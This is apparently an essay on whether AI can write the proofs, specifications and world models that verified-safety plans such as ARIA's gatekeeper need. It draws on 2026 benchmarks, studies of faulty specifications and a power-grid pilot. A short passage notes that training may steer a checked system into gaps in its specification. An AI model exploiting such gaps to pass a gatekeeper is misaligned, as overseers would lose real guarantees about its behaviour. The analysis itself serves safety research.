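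Szegedy had expected superhuman problem-solving to emerge soon after machines learned to translate. OpenAI's model instead produced the argument first and the formal proof afterwards. The same happened on a larger scale in September, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and that formalisation and verification took another 17. If those figures are right, formalisation and verification took about a sixth of the total time.

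On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 of the 372.

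Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. Proof checkers are very good at catching sign errors. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to turn out to be correct or repairable. But he worries about the more than half that have no Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Human referees would find these hard to check quickly. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI slop, and Melissa Lee of Monash University reported that a colleague could not understand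 the manuscript on one of his own favourite problems.

Length alone can make a proof hard to trust. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory central to particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. The proof is 1,147 pages long. A committee of five physicists is holding it back until they are convinced it is correct, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

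A Lean proof does not guarantee that the written proof it accompanies is correct, because the two can differ. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compares the Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and reports that the code often puts stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the matching results in the paper do. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

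This mismatch is a serious defect for mathematicians who want to learn from the paper. It matters less for a gatekeeper, which needs only a valid certificate for the right theorem, not the accompanying prose. But the same kind of mismatch in the theorem itself, rather than in a step of the proof, would mean that the certificate guaranteed less than people believed.

### Proofs about software

Verifying a program means proving many connected facts about code that may soon change, whereas mathematicians mostly prove one statement at a time. The largest test of AI on program verification is the vericoding benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, from Tegmark's group at MIT and the Beneficial AI Foundation. Each task gives the model a specification, and the model writes the program and its proof.

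One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification defines which lists are valid and what number each list stands for. It requires that, for valid inputs, the output is a valid list that stands for their sum. It doesn't describe how to carry a 1 from one column to the next, so the model has to work that out and then prove it correct.

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications in three languages and tested nine models on a cleaned-up selection, without extra training and with five attempts on most tasks. The figures that Tegmark quoted, 27% to 82%, are the shares of tasks that at least one of the nine models solved, and single models did much worse.

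| Language | How it checks a proof | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | An automatic solver does the routine steps; the author supplies hints such as invariants | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus, for Rust programs | The same, but the proof must also cover machine details | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | The author builds the proof with commands that Lean carries out | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

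Dafny's whole numbers have no maximum size, but numbers in a running Rust program do, so a Verus proof must also show that no calculation exceeds it. On a set of tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, at least one model solved 48% in Dafny but 5% in Verus. Bursuc and colleagues think the Lean results were low probably because the models had learned Lean mostly from mathematics.

The models wrote the programs easily but struggled with the proofs, as people do. They failed more often as their solutions grew longer, but the length of the specification was a poor guide to difficulty. Adding a plain-English description of the task made no significant difference.

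In June 2024 the best model could complete the proofs for 68% of an older set of Dafny programs whose code was already written. By September 2025 the best single model could do so for 89%. The rise to 96% that Bursuc and colleagues emphasise compares one model in 2024 with the combined results of nine in 2025.

If the vericoding success rates held for a program of 100 functions as hard as the benchmark tasks, the nine models together would fail on about 18 functions in Dafny, 56 in Verus and 73 in Lean. Those models date from 2025, and the models that proved new theorems in 2026 would presumably do much better. The small size of the tasks is a more lasting limitation. Most have solutions of under 100 lines, and most concern a single function. Proving 100 separate functions correct doesn't involve the work that made seL4's proof so laborious, which was showing that every operation preserved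 invariants about the rest of the kernel.

Researchers have begun to test AI on proofs inside existing code repositories. The May 2026 thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* uses the vericoding benchmark and Dalek Bench, which requires a model to complete or repair Lean proofs in such a repository. These repository tasks are closer to the maintenance work that took the seL4 team up to two person-years for a single set of changes.

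### What a proof costs now

OpenAI said the tokens needed to find its ten August results would cost roughly $2,000 at the public price of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The sentence, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reads as a total for all ten, but Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took it to mean less than $2,000 for each. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without solving. For October, Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result.

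The table sets these figures beside the cost of proofs written by people, assuming that a person-year costs $200,000.

| Work | Reported effort | Cost worked out from it |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture, formalised by people | Over 20 person-years | Over $4 million for one theorem |
| seL4's two main proofs, by hand | 165,000 lines in about 11 person-years | About $13 a line |
| CompCert, by hand | 42,000 lines in about 3 person-years | About $14 a line |
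| OpenAI's ten August results, finding the arguments | $2,000 in total, or up to $2,000 each | $200 to $2,000 per theorem |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | 88 hours to find, 17 to formalise | No price; formalising added 19% to the time |
| OpenAI's October manuscripts | 3 hours of computing per result, from about 4,000 problems | About 32 hours per family of results, if failures took as long |

The AI and human figures cover different work. The team that formalised the Kepler conjecture already had a proof to translate, while the $2,000 paid for finding new arguments and did not cover translating them into Lean, so it gives no price per line.

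If formalising adds a fifth to the cost, as it did to the time for Navier–Stokes, a theorem with a formal proof costs roughly $240 to $2,400. If OpenAI also paid for about ten failures for each success, as the October figures suggest, the cost rises to between $2,600 and $26,000. Even the top of that range is about 1/150 of the cost of the Kepler proof. The comparison favours AI because the Kepler proof was exceptionally large, and the estimate leaves out the cost of training the model and the hours that OpenAI's staff spent on the manuscripts. But these corrections would have to be very large to change the conclusion that, for mathematics, AI has made formal proof far cheaper than it was when the safety plans appeared.

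Nobody seems to have published a comparable price for an AI-written proof about a large program in everyday use. At the rates above for proofs written by hand, seL4's two main proofs cost about $250 per line of C in the kernel. Any figure for AI doing such work now, whether $5 or $50 a line, would be a guess, since cheap theorems and solved exercises are only indirect evidence about a system in which every part depends on the others. Those results do show that AI can find the kinds of invariants and lemmas that took up most of the seL4 team's time.

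### Who supplied the statement

In nearly all of these tests, people supplied the statement to be proved. They translated the Olympiad problems for AlphaProof by hand. Entrants to the Lean leaderboard receive a theorem with a gap where the proof should go, and the vericoding models received a finished specification. Bursuc and colleagues had used AI to translate many of their specifications from other sources, and this was the least reliable part of the benchmark. When they inspected a sample of solved tasks, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations. The proofs for these tasks were valid, but they didn't prove what the original task had asked for.

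OpenAI's results come closer to the whole job because the model also wrote Lean versions of the problems. But most of the questions had been public for years, and experts who know them can judge whether a Lean theorem states them correctly. Some mathematicians told Scientific American that a few of the October questions were so specific that the model had probably come up with them itself.

Szegedy's draft explains why proof was the easier part to automate. A system that learns to write programs from plain descriptions may produce one that runs but does the wrong thing, with no error message to reveal the mistake. He chose mathematics partly because a prover can at least filter out false translations.

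## Can AI write correct specifications?

AI's progress on proofs has been easy to measure because a proof checker can determine whether each proof is correct. A checker cannot determine whether a specification is correct, because that depends on whether it expresses what its author meant. Lahiri (2026) concludes in *Intent Formalization* that the user is the only authority on this. Success rates for AI-written specifications therefore depend on what researchers used as a proxy for the author's intentions.

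One stand-in is an expert's specification, which the AI's version has to match. Showing that the two are equivalent requires a proof, which is often hard. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points to the CLEVER benchmark, which requires such a proof as well as a verified program. AI models succeeded on 0.6% of its tasks, but that figure doesn't show whether the specifications or the proofs were at fault. The other common stand-in is a set of test cases with known answers. These are easier to use, but they miss any error that nobody thought to test for.

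### Three ways to get sorting wrong

A correct specification for a routine that sorts a list of numbers has to require that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it, and that every number occurs exactly as often in the output as in the input. The first requirement is the obvious one, but a routine that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Adding only that the output must have the same length as the input and contain every number in it is still too weak. For the input [1, 1, 2], that version would accept [1, 2, 2].

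Experts miss such gaps too. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny for finding the elements that two lists share. It required everything in the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but an empty result satisfies it. An automated test found the gap, and the repaired version requires an element to be in the result exactly when it is in both lists.

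A specification can also contradict itself. If it requires the output to keep every number in the input and to increase at every step, no output is right for [2, 2]. The programmer will probably notice, because no program can pass. A contradiction in the assumptions is more dangerous, because every program passes. Suppose one line assumes that the input list has at least ten numbers, and another, a thousand lines later, assumes that it has at most five. No list meets both conditions, so the specification requires nothing.

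The third error is to translate an ambiguous request in a way that fits its words but not what the user meant. "Sort the orders by date" leaves open whether two orders from the same day keep their original sequence. Lahiri's example is "remove duplicates", which turns [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4] if the user wants one copy of each number, and into [1, 3, 4] if the user wants to drop every number that occurs twice. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to safety engineering, "Every request is followed by a grant", which could mean in the same step, in the next step, or at some later time. If the request is for a circuit breaker to open, the breaker would behave very differently under each reading. All three translations fit the sentence, and only the person who wrote it knows which one is right.

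### Scores from 2026

Four studies in 2026 scored AI on writing specifications. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) used descriptions of systems in which many parts run at once. Yang and colleagues used short programming exercises. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used programming-contest problems. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) used single statements about what a piece of Java code does.

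| Study | Task | Formal language | Models | Test of correctness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisharat and colleagues | 26 systems, from comments in ordinary language | TLA+ | 25 open-weight models; GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and three others in a smaller test | A parser, then a model checker | 26.6% parsed, 8.6% passed the model checker |
| Yang and colleagues | 164 short exercises | Rocq (the new name of Coq) | Six, up to Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Machine-checked proofs about test cases | Best model: 28% |
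| Wang and colleagues | 1,403 C programs, 903 of them faulty | ACSL | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-pro | A program verifier, then test cases | Faithful specification for 24% to 26% of the faulty programs |
| Liu and colleagues | 541 statements about Java methods | JML | Mainly small models, such as a 32-billion-parameter Qwen | Comparison with the known right answer | Share of answers that were right rose from 75% to 91.6% on one set, and from 64% to 85% on another |

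The TLA+ figures understate what the better models can do because they are averages over all 25 open-weight models, some of them tiny, using whichever of four prompting methods worked best for each measure. The best individual models scored 92.3% on parsing and 53.8% on the model checker. Three of the four prompting methods scored zero on the model checker, but Bisharat and colleagues attribute this to errors such as clashing directories and missing modules, which look more like faults in the test set-up than in the specifications. The models also had little training data, since only a few hundred TLA+ modules are public, compared with millions of samples of C or Python.

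However, passing the model checker is weak evidence that a specification describes the right system. It shows only that the system as described has the listed properties, and the AI wrote both the description and the definitions of those properties.

#### A test that experts also fail

One exercise in Yang and colleagues' study is to sort only the items at every third position of a list. A correct specification requires the output to contain the same items as the input, keep the items at the other positions unchanged, and have the items at every third position in order. To test a specification, Yang and colleagues put a specific input and output into it and had an AI model prove in Rocq that it accepts the pair. Each exercise had about 756 correct pairs on average and ten wrong ones, which they made by introducing errors into a correct program.

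Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote a specification that compiled for 128 of the 164 exercises, and 46 of these passed every test, for a score of 28%. GPT-5 scored 25 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 24. Yang and colleagues also ran the tests with correct pairs on specifications they had written and reviewed themselves, and only 50 passed. If the experts' versions are nearly all right, then most of the failures came from the AI that had to write hundreds of proofs for each exercise. Gemini's 46 passes against the experts' 50 suggest that its specifications were close to theirs on these tasks, apart from the 36 that did not compile.

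The task was easier than real specification work because the prompt included a correct program, which settles most questions about what the exercise means. The exercises are also short and standard, so there are few ways to write a specification that compiles but is subtly wrong.

#### Specifications that copy the bug

In practice nobody knows in advance whether a program is correct, so Wang and colleagues gave each model the problem statement and a human contestant's program without revealing whether the program worked. A faithful specification should pass the verifier if the program is correct and fail if the program is faulty.

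The three models produced a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. Most of the other attempts did not parse, misstated the problem, or were too complicated to classify. In 185 of 2,709 attempts (about 7%), the verifier accepted a faulty program. In 74 of these, the specification was too weak to expose the bug. In the other 111, the model had been "misled", meaning it described what the faulty program did instead of what the problem asked for. This is a fourth kind of error. For example, a model that reads a sorting routine that drops repeated numbers may write a specification that requires dropping them.

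A specification written from a program's code can be easier to verify but prove less, as one correct program shows. The problem it solves defines a sequence of growing diamond shapes, each made by adding a border of cells to the last, and asks how many cells the *n*th one has. When GPT-5.5 saw the problem statement, it wrote a step-by-step definition that matched the statement, but the verifier could not complete the proof. When the model saw only the program, it copied the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1 from the code, and the verifier accepted the program immediately. That proof shows only that the program computes the formula it contains.

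This undermines the propose-and-check loop that worked so well for proof, where the error message from a failed attempt helps the model find a correct one. A correct specification should fail against a faulty program, so a model that keeps revising until the verifier accepts its specification will move towards one that matches the bug. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the model first work out the requirements without seeing the code, and by letting a second AI decide when to stop. This raised the success rate on correct programs from 18% to 24%. On faulty programs the rate rose from 25% to 29% overall, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse after the rounds of revision than before them.

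GPT-5.5 also judged 557 of the programs without using a formal language, reasoning through the code step by step in ordinary English to decide whether each program met its requirement. It accepted 88% of the correct programs and rejected 94% of the faulty ones. When it had to write a formal specification and let the verifier decide, even the best version of this approach accepted only 33% of the correct programs. For these small programs, an AI's informal judgment was more useful than formal verification against a specification written by an AI, although an informal judgment doesn't guarantee that a program is correct.

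GPT-5.5's measured success rate of 26% is probably too low, because Wang and colleagues' automatic classifier could not decide on 303 of its specifications and counted them as failures. If all of those were correct, the rate would be about 60%, so the true rate lies between 26% and 60%. People also inspected a sample of 50 specifications and judged 15 correct, while the classifier had found 7.

#### Older models

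None of the four studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, which produced the mathematical results of 2026. The newest models in the Rocq study date from the end of 2025, and Wang and colleagues switched off the thinking mode of the models they used. It is unclear how much a stronger model would help. GPT-5.5 wrote valid ACSL for 81% of the faulty programs, compared with 54% and 57% for the other two models, but it wrote faithful specifications hardly more often.

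Thinking seems to help models write correct specifications. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.6-Flash, on writing specifications with and without thinking. With thinking, the average share of right answers rose from 24% to 37% on an easier set of tasks and from 10% to 15% on a harder set. These scores are therefore best read as a floor for what AI could do by late 2026. The closest evidence on current frontier models is *claimcheck* (2026), which has them judge specifications instead of writing them.

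### Catching a bad specification

#### Examples and damaged code

A specification is a statement about inputs and outputs, so people can test it before any program exists. A specification for sorting should accept [1, 2, 3] as the sorted form of [3, 1, 2] and reject [1, 2]. To get many plausible wrong outputs, researchers run mutants, which are copies of a correct program with small changes, such as "less than" replaced with "at most", and keep the incorrect outputs.

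The method would catch the sorting specification that allows an empty list, but it would need a test with repeated numbers to catch the one that accepts [1, 2, 2] for [1, 1, 2]. Lahiri adds that the mutants have to resemble the mistakes that people and AI actually make. Some specifications use phrases such as "for every list", which a computer can't simply run. In *AuXSpec* (2026), the AI gets round this by writing each condition twice in Lean, once in a form suited to proof and once in a form that can run on test cases. The two forms then have to mean the same thing.

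#### Independent translations

The specification that translators produce most often can be wrong, even though agreement seems to make a specification more likely to be right. Dai and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-Flash 30 times to specify a task that asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. The most common specification, which appeared eight times, allowed −1 as the answer for every list. The correct one appeared five times.

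Different models share such errors because they learned from similar text, and Dai and colleagues cite evidence of this overlap. To avoid shared errors, the researchers tried building two artificial formal languages for each task from fragments of the model's own first drafts. They cut up the drafts differently for each language so that the model can't reuse the structure of one answer in the other. The method accepts a specification only if a solver proves that a version in one language is equivalent to a version in the other.

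| Method, with Qwen3.6-Flash thinking | Accepted specifications that were right, easier tasks | Accepted specifications that were right, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 37% | 15% |
| Most common answer | 51% | 33% |
| Translate into English and back, keep those that survive | 59% | 31% |
| Agreement between two languages | 76% | 63% |

"Right" here means that the specification rejected every mutant and failed none of the tests with correct outputs, though the solver could leave up to a fifth of those tests undecided. The figures are averages over only the tasks for which the method accepted anything. Across the three model settings, agreement between two languages produced an answer for only 30% of the easier tasks and 9% of the harder ones, while voting did so for 73% and 49%. Voting can't have been right that often, because the first drafts included a right specification for only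 39% of the easier tasks and 13% of the harder ones.

The stricter method usefully declines to answer in most cases where the drafts are bad. But even its accepted specifications were wrong for about a quarter of the easier tasks and over a third of the harder ones. Using two languages reduced shared errors only a little. On the easier tasks, when two specifications were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 22% of the time across languages, compared with 25% within a single language. On the harder tasks, the figure was 6% across languages, compared with 10% within one. The same model drafted the specifications in both languages, and the wrong acceptances mostly occurred where none of the drafts was right.

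#### An AI judge

An AI can also translate a formal specification back into ordinary language, and a second AI can compare the result with the original request. Liu and colleagues use this to check statements about code, such as that an item inserted at a valid position in a list ends up at that position. The translation of one candidate specification covered positions "less than the list size", and the second AI noticed that this left out adding an item at the end of the list. The translator should not see the original request, because it may repeat the request and hide an error. In *claimcheck*, showing the translator the request lowered the score by 0.8 to 3 points, and leaving out the back-translation lowered it by 2.8 to 6 points.

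*claimcheck* tests whether a judge can tell if a formal statement matches a requirement, using 3,234 pairs with statements in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle or Rocq. A third of the pairs are harmless rewrites, so a judge can't score well just by noticing edits. Frontier models given a single prompt averaged between 79.6% and 84% across the types of case. In Dafny, they disputed 20% of the faithful specifications and missed a quarter of the cases where the defect was in the requirement.

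Suppose a judge with those error rates reads 1,000 AI drafts. If 100 are wrong, it flags 75 of them along with 180 good ones, so people have to read 255. It passes the other 745, and 25 of these, about 3%, are wrong. If 500 are wrong, people have to read 475, and 125 of the 525 that the judge passes are wrong, or 24%. An AI judge therefore saves a lot of reading when the drafts are mostly correct already. It can also miss errors that come from misunderstandings it shares with the AI that wrote the drafts.

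#### Asking about one case

People can judge examples more easily than they can read formulas. If two candidate specifications differ, a program can search for an input on which they give different results and ask the user what should happen. In Liu and colleagues' example, two candidates for the insertion statement differ only when somebody inserts an empty value, so the program asks about that case. Dai and colleagues found a similar disagreement by accident. One task asks whether a word or any rotation of it appears inside another word, but its description doesn't specify the answer when one of the words is empty. In that case, the answer was yes under most of the model's specifications in one language and no under most of those in the other.

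This method can miss errors because it asks about a case only if at least one draft gets that case right. If every draft accepts an empty list as the result of sorting a non-empty one, the user is never asked about it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a program with access to the correct specification answered the questions, so the results don't account for real users making mistakes or getting bored.

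#### Sanity properties

Some checks need no example. Andresel and colleagues use a solver to search for a course of events that satisfies all the requirements. If none exists, the solver identifies which requirements conflict. This catches contradictions, including the one that requires a list to have at least ten and at most five numbers. A specification that requires nothing passes this check, so *AuXSpec* also uses AI judges to look for conditions that are always true.

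For sorting numbers, a stronger property is that the specification allows only one output for each input. The first specification fails because it accepts both [] and [1] for the input [1], while the complete one passes. But a specification that requires sorting from largest to smallest also passes, so sanity properties can show that a specification is precise but not that it describes the intended task. The properties also have to suit the task. If orders from the same day may appear in any sequence, a correct specification allows several outputs for the same input and fails this property.

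### Lahiri's case for partial specifications

Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, thinks people can benefit from formal specifications that are incomplete. He defines *intent formalisation* as translating what a user wants into a set of specifications that a computer can check, and distinguishes it from autoformalisation, which aims to translate a complete text in full. Because users' requests are seldom complete, he proposes a range of specifications, from partial ones that take little effort to complete ones that take a lot, and suggests that developers go only as far along it as their program needs.

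| Kind of specification | Example for the sorting routine | How a computer checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Sorting [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3] | Runs the routine on that input |
| Code contracts | A line that raises an error if the output is out of order | Checks every time the routine runs |
| Logical contracts | For every list, the output is in order and has the same items | Proves it for all inputs |
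| Domain-specific languages | A full description in a special notation | Generates the program from the description, so the two always match |

The best evidence that AI can help write simple specifications, such as examples of correct output, comes from TiCoder. This tool writes several candidate programs for a request and looks for inputs on which they differ. If the request is for the elements that two lists share, it might ask the user whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the candidates that keep repeats. In a study of 15 professional developers, using TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. For more elaborate specifications, 3DGen turned the ordinary-language standards for 20 network formats into formal descriptions, from which another tool generated parsers that provably match those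 descriptions.

AI-written conditions on the output of Java functions caught one in eight real bugs in a standard collection, including some that an older, non-AI tool had missed. Lahiri thinks one good condition that must hold for a whole module at all times can replace hundreds about single functions, which makes human review much more manageable. He took part in much of the research he surveys, and he says most of it concerns small benchmark problems. He lists real systems, changes to existing code and checking specifications among the open problems.

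The argument for partial specifications is strong for ordinary software. A check that catches one bug in eight is worth having if it takes almost no effort, and the bugs it misses are no worse than before. HACMS also got a great deal of security from modest properties about which components could command which others. Dalrymple's preference for prohibitions over goals is also a choice of partial specification.

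The seven bugs in eight that a partial specification misses are accidents, and most of them do little harm. In the safety plans, however, training may steer the system that a gatekeeper checks into a gap in the specification, which was one of the objections to the Open Agency Architecture. A partial specification can still be enough if what it covers would prevent the catastrophe, as in the example of limiting the volume to protect a listener's ears. Somebody has to argue outside the formal system that it would, and TiCoder's success gives little reason to think that AI can make that argument.

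### What has become cheap

AI has made first drafts of specifications very cheap. Yang and colleagues report that their 164 expert specifications took several person-weeks to write and review. If that means four weeks, each took about an hour, or $100 at the rate used above for proofs. Dai and colleagues' methods used about 20,000 to 100,000 tokens to generate 30 responses per task. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that is at most $1 per task, so drafting with AI is at least 100 times cheaper than expert writing. If only one task in five ends with a right specification, each right one costs at most $5 on average.

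It is hard to tell which drafts are wrong. None of the studies above timed how long an expert takes to check an AI's specification, so any estimate of the time saved is a guess. If checking takes half as long as writing, and people check everything, the cost per specification falls only from $100 to about $50. With the AI judge from the earlier example, and one draft in ten wrong, people would check 255 drafts out of 1,000. This would take about 130 hours, roughly an eighth of the 1,000 hours needed to write them all by hand, but they would accept 25 wrong specifications without reading them. If more of the drafts were wrong, people would save less time and accept more errors.

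Cheaper proofs should help a little with checking specifications. Working on seL4's proof exposed many mistakes in its specification, and AI can now attempt such proofs for much less. This works if the code and the specification come from different sources. If one AI writes both, or writes the specification after reading the code, both may contain the same mistake, as happened with the 111 misled specifications.

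All of these figures come from tasks in which somebody already knew the right answers. People can test a sorting specification against thousands of lists, and a wrong output is obvious. Dalrymple's formula for harm compares who is harmed with and without the AI. To test it, somebody would first have to decide, case by case, whether a person was harmed, which is the judgement the specification was supposed to make exact.

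## Can AI model power grids, supply chains and computer systems?

A measurement can show that a formal world model is false, but not that a specification is, although a specification can misstate its author's wishes. If the thermostat's room drops to 15 degrees, the room has violated the specification, but that doesn't make the specification false. If a thermometer shows the temperature falling faster than the model allows, the model is wrong.

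A modeller therefore needs data as well as exact language. The most important data are often the scarcest. A grid operator, for example, has records of many ordinary days but few blackouts. Wider ranges make a model harder to refute, but they can also lead the checker to reject harmless systems, as with the Open Agency Architecture.

The difficulty also depends on what the modeller can start from. A modeller can use source code for a computer system and the laws of physics for a power grid, but for a supply chain has mostly records and the memories of the people who run it.

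### Computer systems

Software is the easiest case. In its call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA argues that if attackers can only send bits through wires, people can in principle describe everything the system might do. This argument does not cover misconfigured systems, tricked employees or attacks on the physical hardware.

Bisharat and colleagues' model checker could not tell whether an AI-written TLA+ description matched a real system. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, tested such descriptions against the systems themselves. They chose eleven real pieces of software, between 175 and 5,360 lines long, and asked language models to describe each one in TLA+. Every description faced four tests:

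1. Syntax. A parser checks that the description is valid TLA+.
2. Running. A model checker explores the states that the description allows and counts how many of its actions take place without an error.
3. Conformance. The researchers add logging to the real program, run it, and check whether the description allows each step in the log. The score is the share of the program's actions that match.
4. Properties. The model checker tests the description against properties that the researchers supplied.

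The conformance test is a small-scale model validation, and it is possible because anybody can run a program as often as they like.

The simplest of the systems is a spinlock, which lets one thread of a program use a shared resource while the other threads keep retrying. Its description needs only two variables (whether the lock is taken and what each thread is doing) and three actions (start trying, acquire and release). One required property is that two threads never hold the lock at once. A much harder system is the part of Etcd, a widely used database, that implements Raft, a procedure for keeping identical records on several servers even if some of them crash.

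Cheng and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 in two main ways. The models either wrote a description directly from the code, or translated the code statement by statement and then assembled the result. Each model had five attempts, with up to three rounds of corrections, and only its best attempt counted.

| System and method | Models that reached the conformance test | Conformance | Required properties that held |
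|---|---|---|---|
| Spinlock, written directly | All four | 100% for Claude Sonnet 4, 80% for the others | 86% to 100% |
| Spinlock, translated | All four | 100% | 86% to 100% |
| Etcd's Raft, written directly | Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 69% |
| Etcd's Raft, translated | Claude Sonnet 4 | 15% | 92% |

Claude Sonnet 4's translated description of Raft had 92% of the required properties but matched only 15% of the program's actions. A proof about that description could be valid and still establish almost nothing about Etcd.

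Across all the systems, the descriptions violated 8.3% of the *safety* properties, which forbid something bad, and 41.9% of the *liveness* properties, which require something good to happen eventually. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the AI models reason poorly about time. The gap may also arise because a description in which very little happens automatically satisfies most prohibitions. This matters for Dalrymple's plans, which consist mostly of prohibitions.

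Many failures were trivial, such as using mathematical symbols that TLA+ does not accept, mixing in Python, or leaving constants undefined. In more serious failures, the AI models lost track of the main logic among debugging code and comments. They also sometimes imitated well-known TLA+ descriptions from their training data and left out what was particular to the system they were describing. A textbook description of Raft would miss any bug caused by Etcd's departures from the textbook.

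Newer models would probably avoid most of the trivial errors, and the researchers deliberately used simple methods. The descriptions were of some use, since they reproduced known bugs in five systems. But the tests left out part of the job, because Cheng and colleagues told the models which actions to describe and which details to ignore. Human modellers have to think carefully about those choices.

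People also still had to collect the evidence. Adding a system to the benchmark took about four days, mostly spent making the program log its behaviour. By comparison, Cheng and colleagues say experts need months or years to write such a description by hand.

The researchers also gave the models only the logs, without any code. The resulting descriptions failed when run, so the main results leave them out. This was one simple method with models from 2025, but it is the test that most resembles modelling a system that nobody designed, where only measurements are available.

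### ARIA's application teams

ARIA's application projects dealt with physical systems. In its August 2024 call, ARIA set aside £5.4m for about ten teams to run pilots of 12 to 15 months, finishing by the end of March 2026. The suggested areas included energy, transport, telecommunications, supply chains and clinical trials. Some teams would develop products, and others would be potential customers who supplied data and said what they needed.

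Each product team had to understand its customers, find data, and write test problems that started simple and became harder. The teams were to get the programme's AI tools only in a second phase, worth a little over £8m, which ARIA later cancelled. The pilots are therefore better evidence of what modelling involves than of how much of it AI can do.

ARIA also told applicants that it was not looking for verified software, partly because AI researchers already accepted that this was possible and valuable. It noted that the gatekeeper is simpler for software because the world model is implicit in the specification. For example, a specification for a sorting routine contains all the information about lists that the proof needs, but a specification for a heat pump or a box of vaccine doesn't contain all the physical information that a proof would need.

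### A power grid with millions of small devices

One of the pilots, the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, ran from February 2025 to May 2026. Britain expects to connect millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries to its grid over the next decade. Small changes in when they run could provide as much flexibility as several large power stations, but there are too many of them for one central computer to direct. Researchers have therefore tried *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in which each device has its own controller and the controllers learn together by trial and error. Thomas Morstyn, who leads the project, called the lack of rigorous safeguards "the fundamental gap for industry adoption" in the university's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*.

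The team planned to write test problems of increasing size, build software for training and comparing controllers, and then extend the software to ARIA's gatekeeper. *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) describes the team's main published method, which trains a separate neural network for each device. In use, each network receives only its own device's readings and does not communicate with the others. During training, the networks act inside a model of the local grid that calculates voltages from the power each device draws. Because the model is differentiable, training can trace a fall in voltage back to one car's charging and adjust that car's controller.

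Electrical engineers have used the equations in that model for generations, so AI wasn't needed to discover them. The uncertain part is how people will use the devices. In an invented example, 20 homes share one cable, and each charging car lowers the voltage at the end of the street by 1.5 volts. If the supply starts at 240 volts and must not fall below 216 volts, up to 16 cars can charge at once.

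The electrical part of the model is then finished, but it doesn't predict how many cars will be charging. If each car charges at 6 pm with probability 0.3, independently of the others, 17 or more will charge together about once in 1.8 million evenings. If the electricity company offers a cheap rate from midnight and every household sets a timer for it, all 20 will charge together every night.

A controller that can switch chargers off avoids part of the problem. Proving that the voltage stays above 216 volts then requires a model of the cable and the switches, but not of when people plug in. However, the owners also want their cars charged by morning, and a specification that includes this requires a model of their habits. The Smith Institute, a mathematical consultancy, models household flexibility for Britain's National Energy System Operator and refines its models as data arrive from a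 trial called CrowdFlex. The trial is still testing how people respond to different incentives, and more computing power won't produce those responses sooner.

PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists the project's two key outputs as GradMAP and a demonstration that AI data centres could help steady the grid's frequency by quickly limiting their processors' power use. Neither entry mentions a formal guarantee. GradMAP uses primal–dual training, which usually raises the penalty for breaking a limit until the controllers keep within it. This can make violations rare in the situations that come up during training, but a gatekeeper would need a proven bound for every situation the model allows.

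### Medicines in the supply chain

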